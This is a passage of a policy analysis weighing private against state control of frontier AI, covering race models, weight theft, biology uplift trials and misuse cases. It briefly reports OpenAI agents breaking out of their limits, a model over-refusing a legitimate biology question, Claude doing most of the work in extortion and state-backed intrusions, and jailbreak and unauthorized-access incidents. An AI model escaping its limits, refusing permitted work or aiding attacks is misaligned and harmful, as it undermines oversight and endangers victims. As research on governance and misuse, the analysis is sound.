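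*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that foreign governments that see the US cut off access will want their own frontier models or less restrictive suppliers. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious choice because the US cannot recall them.

### A state takeover

No country has merged its frontier labs, so there is no direct evidence of how a merger would affect a lead. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a merged project could move faster because it would have all the labs' chips. It could also be slowed down, because it would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. China might respond by merging its own labs or by blockading Taiwan, where nearly all the most advanced chips are made.

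A merger could pay off eventually but be dangerous at first. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the merger stops progress for four months while officials vet staff, move equipment and decide who is in charge. The lead falls to two months. If the pooled chips then make the project 30% faster than the old leader, it regains 0.3 months of lead every month and needs another 13 months to get back to six. A government that expected the decisive period to come within a year would therefore have chosen a bad time to merge its labs, because its lead would still be below six months.

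Losing staff would make the delay longer. There are no good figures for how many researchers would leave, but the Fable order suggests one reason they might. It cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's best models overnight, and a state programme that required security clearances might exclude many of the same people permanently. Some would take what they know to a foreign rival.

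Better protection against theft of model weights is one of the main arguments for a takeover. Forethought reasons that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and access to the government's best defences. But it would also be a more attractive target. China might attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project would have more people and buildings to infiltrate. Forethought does not know whether the better security would outweigh the greater effort to steal the weights. It is more confident that a merger would keep out thieves less capable than China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to keep trying.

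Suppose there is an 80% chance that China makes a serious attempt to steal from the separate labs, and such an attempt succeeds half the time. The chance of theft is then 40%, as in the earlier example. If a merged project is certain to be attacked, its defenders have to hold the success rate below 40% to make theft less likely than it is with separate labs. If the merger also shortens the lead by a month, the rate has to be below 25% for the merger to help. Forethought points out that the government could instead provide strong security to several labs or require it of them, which might bring much of the protection without the disruption.

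### The gainers compared

The table covers the case where the leader is an American company. "Rival state" means China, and "malicious users" are people who want to use a model for crime or attacks.

| Route | Rival company | Rival state | Open-weight users | Malicious users | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better release by a rival | Gains most | Gains if the rival is Chinese | Gain if the rival publishes its weights | Gain if the rival's safeguards are weaker | Gains better or cheaper models |
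| Distillation | Gains most, and saves money | Gains through its companies | Gain when the copier publishes its weights | Gain if the copy lacks safeguards | Gains cheaper models but faces more misuse |
| Theft of weights | Gains if the thief shares them | Gains most if it is the thief | Gain only if the weights leak | Gain greatly if the weights leak | Loses |
| Voluntary pause | Gains time unless it pauses too | Gains if the pause is long | See the gap to closed models narrow | Gain little | Gains if the time goes into safety |
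| Government order or dispute | Gains customers | Gains little from a short order | Gain little directly, though more customers may join them | Lose access to the model | Gains if the danger was real, otherwise loses a useful product |
| State takeover | Foreign rivals gain during the disruption, and domestic ones disappear into the project | Gains at first, but may face a stronger rival later | Gain little, and may lose American releases | Lose access unless the weights leak | Gains if theft and misuse fall, but may lose access |

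## Whether racing makes private and state developers less careful

A lab that tests a new model for two extra months may find a dangerous fault, but a rival that skips the tests can start selling two months earlier. If every lab worries about falling behind, they may all end up less careful than any of them would like. This is one of the main arguments for a state takeover, because a single national project would have no domestic competitor to hurry it. It would still have foreign competitors, though, and a government may want to beat a rival state even more than a company wants to beat another company.

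Researchers cannot run the AI race once under companies and again under governments to compare the results, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. Some also comes from a laboratory experiment and from what companies and officials did in 2026.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

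A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one team drops to 0.9 while the other stays at 1, it wins 59.5% of the time and expects 0.536, so it gains by reducing safety. The other team then has a reason to reduce safety too. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where each expects 0.25, because a team that dropped further to 0.4 would expect only 0.238. At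 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each team expects half of what it would with complete safety on both sides.

For n teams the safety level is μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

### Why more rivals, more enmity and more knowledge add danger

A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or four. But the cut harms the team only if it wins, and a team with four equal rivals wins a fifth of the time, compared with half the time against one. Each team therefore cuts safety more when there are more rivals. Enmity between teams also leads them to cut more, because it makes losing worse.

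Knowledge matters because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If every team knows how capable all the teams are, the runner-up can see how much safety it would have to give up to overtake the leader, and the leader has to give up enough safety to make overtaking unattractive. The leader's safety level is then its lead in capability divided by e, again up to 1, so two closely matched teams both have almost no room for caution.

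The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. At the lower enmity, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge because teams that discover they are far apart in capability have less reason to cut corners. More teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 4, enmity of 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

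Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. At μ = 1, skipping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. That assumption is probably too pessimistic. At μ = 2, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take every precaution, even at full enmity. Making precautions quicker and cheaper could therefore do as much good as removing a competitor.

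The model also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. That is fair for two months of testing before a release, but less so for work that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably, which customers pay for. The race in the model also has a single finish line, while real labs release a new system every few months and can learn from small accidents before a large one.

Later work supports the point about the number of developers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

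### When the racers are states

Suppose a merger on each side turns a race among five companies with enmity of 0.5 into a race between two states with enmity of 1. If all the developers know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the table stays at 67%. If the companies' enmity was only 0.25, the mergers raise the chance from 45% to 67%. Companies may well have lower enmity than states, because a company in second place can still sell its model, while a government in second place may fear for its country's survival.

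States can also wait to deploy a dangerous technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states choosing between waiting and deploying now. The state that is behind waits if it is only moderately hostile to the leader, or if it is too weak to have much chance. If it is very hostile and fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

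For example, suppose the state that is behind is sure to lose if it waits, and that it values a win at 0, a defeat at −e and a disaster at −1. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing. Deploying is better for it whenever e is above 0.4. If its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, e would have to be above 0.8.

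China is about six months behind the United States, so it looks more like a capable follower than one with no hope of catching up. A somewhat longer American lead might therefore make China more reckless, even if it let the United States be more careful.

Safety research can backfire in this model too. If a weapon has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, both states may decide not to deploy it. If research reduces the risk to 15%, one of them may deploy it, which raises the total danger. This effect disappears if the states would have deployed the weapon anyway.

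Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for a race between states defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at nearly all mental work, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, and the state that built the system would be in danger if it lost control of it. They add that such a system would concentrate power at home. A well-informed government should therefore prefer that both sides hold back, and race only if it expects the other to, a situation they call a trust dilemma.

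In a simple example, a state gets 10 points if it and its rival both hold back, 7 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will too. Inspections that raise its estimate of that chance from 30% to 50% would change its decision. But if racing alone were worth 12 points, it would race whatever it believed about its rival, and inspections would help only if they came with penalties for cheating.

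Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks doubtful now, because companies that openly aim at AGI use the same chips and methods for that work as for the models they sell to the public.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about racing. Its model has a "suicide region", in which developers invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. If one stops, the other continues, so the shared risk remains and the one that stopped loses its chance to control the technology. The disagreement is about whether a state can get its rival to stop by offering to stop itself. If neither state can check that the other has stopped, the more pessimistic model seems closer to how officials would reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI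 Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

### Competition that rewards caution

Competition can also make developers safer. Forethought points out that rival labs have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have a reason to build safer models, provided customers want them and can tell the difference. A single project would lose most of these incentives.

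*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formalises the argument about customers. In the paper's model, a provider sells access to an AI system to businesses that bear costs when the system is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Stronger competition among those businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. This result is little evidence about competition among the labs, and it covers only harms that fall on customers. A business has much less reason to pay for a system that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon than for one that does not delete the business's files.

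A lab also has a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe that would put it out of business. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both run a continuing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and each can hold back without expecting the other to exploit it. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, and the outcome depends largely on what each company expects of its rival.

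How high the risk must be is uncomfortable. If the yearly risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the two companies earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing only when that risk exceeds

(1 − g) × (growth rate of profits when both race)

where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full racing speed. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half speed, the threshold is 10% a year. At a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe, both companies would make more money by racing.

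The result is so stark because the companies in the model count only their own profits. A government that cared about its citizens' lives should want to slow down at a much lower level of risk, which is a good argument for giving it some control. But it would still ignore the harm to people in other countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar point about its two-player race, in which even a player that fully accounts for its own ruin ignores the equal harm to the other player.

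Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a company with hidden capabilities can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. In their model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can keep holding back for as long as it sees the other doing so. Publishing capabilities is therefore most useful when developers have some agreement to protect, and riskier when two close rivals have none.

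### Slowing companies without merging them

A government can reduce the competitive pressure on labs without owning them by setting a minimum standard that all of them must meet, so that none gains by going below it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report. Labs could also agree on precautions among themselves, but they worry that competition authorities would treat this as collusion. The government could remove that worry by specifying which kinds of cooperation it allows.

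Taxes and public purchases can change how much developers want to win. Economists study such questions with the all-pay contest, in which every competitor pays for its effort but only the winner collects the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 1, a developer invests x and its rivals together invest y. Its chance of winning is

a × x / (b + x + y)

where a is the highest chance its technology allows and b measures the difficulty of the problem.

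With a = 0.4, b = 1 and a cost of 0.1 for each unit invested, a developer without active rivals makes the most profit by investing 1, which gives it a 20% chance of success. A developer that mainly wants to win, and only has to avoid an expected loss, invests 3, which raises its chance to 30%. That investment also keeps out rivals with higher costs, because they would expect to lose money. So a race this expensive may never have many serious competitors.

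A 75% tax on the prize would make both kinds of developer give up. If the tax applied only to dangerous systems, it would push them towards safer ones. The government could instead offer to buy a less powerful system, as a kind of second prize, but this can also make the dominant system more likely to be built. If the offer raised the expected reward for each level of effort by half, the developer that mainly wants to win would invest 5, and its chance of building the dominant system would rise to 33%.

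Taxes influence companies because companies have to cover their costs. A state programme can run at a loss for years, and taxing it would only move money between government accounts. A government that takes over the labs to stop them racing would therefore give up some of its tools for slowing them down.

### What a merger does to the race

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a lightly regulated private industry with a US national project. They reject both options, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They list "corporate racing" as a drawback of light regulation and "arms race" as a drawback of the national project. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both, and the risk of war as higher with the national project. These ratings are the two researchers'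 judgments, but they fit the models of races between states.

Forethought expects a single Western project to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and good regulation could reduce racing between separate labs without merging them. How much a merger helps therefore depends on how well the government would otherwise regulate the labs.

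A merger's effect on the race with China depends largely on the American lead. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level in the Armstrong model is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. Suppose the leading American lab is 0.1 ahead of its nearest domestic rival, with enmity of 0.5, and 0.4 ahead of China, with enmity of 1. (This stretches the model, which gives all teams the same enmity.) Competition with the domestic rival limits the lab's safety level to 0.2. If the two American labs merge, only the race with China remains, and the level can rise to 0.4. If China responds by halving the gap, the level falls back to 0.2, the same as before the merger.

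Forethought thinks China would likely respond to a merger of the Western labs, and its best guess is that the merger would not significantly reduce the risk of AI taking over. It says it could be wrong, for instance if China lacks the computing power to keep up. That is a serious possibility, because Chinese developers are short of chips and money.

Even a larger lead helps only if the project uses the extra time to be careful. Forethought thinks a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. But a government that had merged its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to pause then, even with a lead of several months.

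### How people and developers behave under pressure

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

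Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to take more risks when behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. The game's setbacks also affected only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone.

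A change in Anthropic's policy is more direct evidence. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. The new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

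This is close to the Armstrong model's prediction that a leader that knows its rivals' strength can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A lab at most two months ahead, as Anthropic was in November, could rarely claim a significant lead, so it would rarely have to pause under this policy.

Competition has not made labs abandon all caution, since OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 while rivals were close behind. However, OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had already broken out of their limits, so they show that a lab will stop after an accident but are weaker evidence that it would stop to prevent one.

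Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei called for slower development across the industry in September, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. One would expect such statements from companies that would slow down if their rivals did too. The statements would also suit established companies that want protection from newcomers, as critics of government intervention have suggested.

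There is less evidence about how a state would behave, because no government runs a frontier programme. The head of the US Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, has said, "The risk of not being first is high." In the models' terms, this is high enmity, and an official who thinks this way would accept more danger for the same lead. This single remark does not show how much delay the official would accept for safety.

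Fear of Chinese access was one of the reported reasons for the US government's June order against Fable 5, so competition may have motivated the order as well as caution. An adviser could put Anthropic's condition to the officials who would run a state programme, and ask how many months ahead of China they would need to be before agreeing to a pause.

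## Whether private leadership gives lone actors dangerous capabilities

A lab can take every precaution against accidents and still sell its model to someone who wants to hurt people. This is a separate argument for state control, and it has four premises:

1. Companies earn money by selling access to as many people as they can.
2. The models give some of those people real uplift towards serious harm.
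3. The safeguards that should stop them sometimes fail.
4. A state programme would give access to far fewer people.

The premise about money is mostly true because labs depend on sales, although they have held back some of their most dangerous products. The other three premises need more evidence.

Dario Amodei, whose own company sells access to AI, wrote that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* If many such people had an easy way to kill millions, he expects one of them would eventually do it. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and that the few who do seldom have the biological training and resources for a deadly attack. Amodei could agree with this, because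 he worries that AI will supply the missing training.

### Why a few malicious people could be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In Aeon, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe call the idea that the urn contains a black ball the "vulnerable world hypothesis". If it is true, some level of technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless there is policing or global governance on an unprecedented scale. They leave open whether the hypothesis is true, but think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

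One of their thought experiments, "easy nukes", imagines that individuals could make nuclear weapons with simple methods and materials. The police could not stop every bomb-maker in advance, governments would have no reliable way of acting together, and among billions of people a few would use the bomb even if it cost them their own lives. If N people have the means to attack, and each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is

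1 − (1 − p)^N

If each capable person has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, a thousand such people create a 0.1% chance of at least one attack that year, and a million create a 63% chance. The number of people with access can therefore matter a great deal even if almost all of them are harmless.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and he warns against relying too much on governance. The hypothesis also gives only partial support to a national AI project. If AI is a black ball, one government's custody of its own models does not stop another country or company from building the same thing.

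### How much the models help a novice

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 internet access alone. For eight weeks the participants worked in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, in this case a harmless one, from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods, and the models ran without the extra filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

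Four people with access to models (5.2% of that group) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). Too few people finished in either group for the one-person difference to be meaningful, so the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is compatible with anything from a moderate hindrance to help that more than doubles the success rate.

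The estimated multiplier for the three central tasks together was 1.32, which amounts to an uplift of about two percentage points over the internet group's 6.6%. Other results also suggested that the models helped a little. Of the participants who had them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those who didn't. Participants with the models also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

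Most people had expected a larger effect. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would succeed. Both figures were too high. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can rule out a very large effect of those models on a typical task, but not a smaller effect that would still be worrying.

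The trial also differs from a real attempt. The participants' work was easier than an attacker's because they had a ready laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker would probably use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

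#### Why newer models may help more

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out where they had failed. One task began with choosing the right DNA fragments from a supplied set, a purely computational problem. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right fragments. Many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

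If 56 people had started correctly, only 21% of them would have managed the hands-on work, but with 29 the figure is 41%. Bad advice from the models therefore seems to explain some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. However, the people who chose wrongly may also have been the clumsiest in the laboratory, in which case better advice would have helped them less than these numbers suggest.

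Models help far more with work that a novice can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with or without access to models from around mid-2025. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may favour the novices. On many tests the models did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that uplift could grow as people learn to use them.

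No published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites research in which current frontier models could accurately guide a user through recreating a dangerous virus. A novice might still be unable to follow that guidance successfully.

Nor are the newest models good at every part of laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave them the records of 20 real experiments and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which came from what the laboratory had actually decided. They did much better with a one-sentence hint. An expert could supply that hint and a novice usually could not, so a model of this kind may give more uplift to a trained biologist than to the amateur of the lone-actor argument. (The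 experiments concerned drug discovery and genomics, and each model had one try at each.)

Some expert testers are more alarmed. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman told the New York Times that one chatbot, in a hypothetical attack scenario, was "answering questions that I hadn’t thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). A model that provides information a novice would not know to ask for could narrow the gap between amateurs and experts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

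#### What the developers say

Developers publish their own judgments in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise could not make chemical or biological weapons, though it was uncertain. It assumes that the stronger Claude Opus 5 has what it calls CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but does not assume it has CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Anthropic found the CB-2 judgment harder to make for Mythos 5, which it thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards.

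CB-1 is closer than CB-2 to the danger from lone actors. In an outside review of the judgment on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR explains that the CB-2 tests measure whether a model could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need. A lone amateur has no such team, and a model that fails those tests could still help with a known weapon.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which another developer, Reflection, compared its model Beam with Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Novices wrote a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, and graders checked it for 14 things a workable plan would need. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The trial did not find material uplift, but a small sample with one extreme result and no laboratory work is too little evidence to show there was none.

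These companies are judging products they want to sell, so an adviser should ask for the underlying results and have someone independent repeat the tests. On the evidence so far, uplift in physical biology was probably small in mid-2025 and is probably larger now, but nobody has measured by how much.

### What offenders have already done with AI

AI companies' threat reports describe accounts that the companies caught and closed. The case that best fits the lone-actor argument is in Anthropic's August 2025 report. One criminal used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish their data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Such a campaign would normally need several skilled people.

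In November 2025 Anthropic described a larger operation, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. But a state-backed group can hire hackers and use Chinese models, so closing Claude to the public would have slowed the group less than it would have slowed the lone extortionist.

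Militant groups fall between these two cases. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for combat operations and designing explosive devices. Boko Haram already has money, members and weapons. If the American labs became a state programme, it would lose some convenience but could keep using DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

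Individual attackers have also used AI. Police said the soldier who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He was the only person who died. OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet. Like the other cases, this one shows that offenders use AI, but not whether they would have failed without it.

Threat reports also miss whatever the companies fail to detect, and they cannot cover open-weight models that people run on their own machines, so they are a poor guide to how much misuse there is. Still, the extortion case is stronger evidence of uplift than anything published about biology. A lone actor can most easily turn AI's help into harm through computer crime, because a hacker needs no laboratory and can test a model's advice within minutes.

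The same skill helps defenders. Mythos found 271 security flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*. A state that kept such a model to itself would have to decide whether to share the flaws it found or keep them secret for its own hackers to use.

### Safeguards and restricted releases

Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests and watch accounts for misuse. They usually also run classifiers, which are separate filters that check questions and answers. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet users who want advanced capabilities.

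In mid-2025 the safeguards were weak. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the novices in the study of computer-based tasks reported little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm. The novices were working on test questions rather than planning attacks, so some of that information may have been harmless.

Safeguards have improved since then. Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US and British governments, spent thousands of hours trying to get past its protections. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden hacking help, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company also said it did not think any model could currently be made perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

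Stricter filters also block honest users. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test with one legitimate question about analysing patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert rated the best open-weight answers above Opus 5's. One question proves little about the models in general, but the result illustrates how strict filters can lead a biologist to use a model that no company monitors.

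#### Selling two versions of a model

A company can sell a model widely while keeping its most dangerous functions for a few customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has more limits on biology and cybersecurity than Mythos. Similarly, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company planned to give the model's full abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

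A leading private lab does not have to sell everything to everyone. But it decides what to sell and to whom, and it loses money if it is too restrictive.

Restricted access can also fail. Members of a private online group got into the first version of Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. They used the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor and information from the data leak at Mercor. They reportedly used the model to build simple websites and attacked nobody. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

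The public was lucky that those people just wanted to try an unreleased model. A criminal with the same access could have used it to look for flaws to exploit. A state programme would also have contractors, so it would have to guard against the same failure.

### Dangerous tools in government hands

Governments have long kept pathogens and secret hacking tools that very few people can access. Two failures show how a lone actor might still benefit from them.

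In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media offices and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory (CIDRAP News, *NRC*, 2011). He killed himself that July while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

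The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science in its investigation. The resulting committee report, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), found that genetic tests were consistent with the spores having come from a flask at Ivins's laboratory, but that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this or rule out other sources. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the attacker had needed. It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that its conclusion rested on the whole investigation, including ordinary detective work, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011).

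If the FBI was right, a government scientist carried out the attack alone, using skills and materials that almost no member of the public had. Vetting had kept the number of people with that access small, but it did not stop one of them from using it to attack. If the FBI was wrong, an insider is still a likely suspect, because the strain had spread to research centres around the world and the attacker may have come from another laboratory.

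The second failure was a leak of hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2017, and how it got them has never become public. That May, attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment. It spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

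WannaCry was probably the work of a state, since the American and British governments blamed North Korea for it. But once the tools were public, any criminal could download them too, and the same would be true of leaked model weights.

An adviser cannot estimate from these two cases how often state custody fails, because successful secrecy goes unreported. Governments have also kept many dangerous things from lone actors for decades, above all nuclear weapons. But a nuclear weapon is harder to steal than a file, and governments don't have to let thousands of staff use one every day.

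A state programme also might not keep its models secret. The main examples so far, Switzerland's Apertus, Abu Dhabi's Falcon models and the planned American Genesis-Science-1, are all open-weight because their sponsors want scientists and companies to use them. Those sponsors might be stricter with a model as capable as Mythos, but state ownership would not by itself ensure narrow access, so the programme would need a rule requiring it.

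### A worked comparison

The following example estimates attacks by lone actors under each arrangement. All the numbers are assumptions, and only the relationships between them matter.

| | Private lab | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1 billion users | 10,000 staff |
| Share who are malicious | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Malicious people with access | 100 | 0.1 |
| Share of them who get past safeguards | 5% | No such barrier |
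| Chance that each of those succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Attacks a year | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Attacks a year with an equal open-weight model | 1.05 | 1.01 |

Without the open-weight model, the private lab leads to one attack every 20 years on average and the state programme to one every 100 years. The example assumes that the state's staff are 100 times as likely as the public to be malicious, which is harsh, and ten times as likely to succeed, because they are skilled and use the model without safeguards. The state programme still leads to a fifth as many attacks because so few people have access to its model.

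The state's advantage depends on several assumptions. If the lab improved its safeguards so that only 1% of malicious users got past them, it would match the state at 0.01 attacks a year. Even without that improvement, the two arrangements would cause equal harm if an insider's attack did five times as much harm as an outsider's. However, the table leaves out the lab's own employees, who would add 0.005 attacks a year to the lab's total if 5,000 of them had unguarded access and were as risky as the state's staff.

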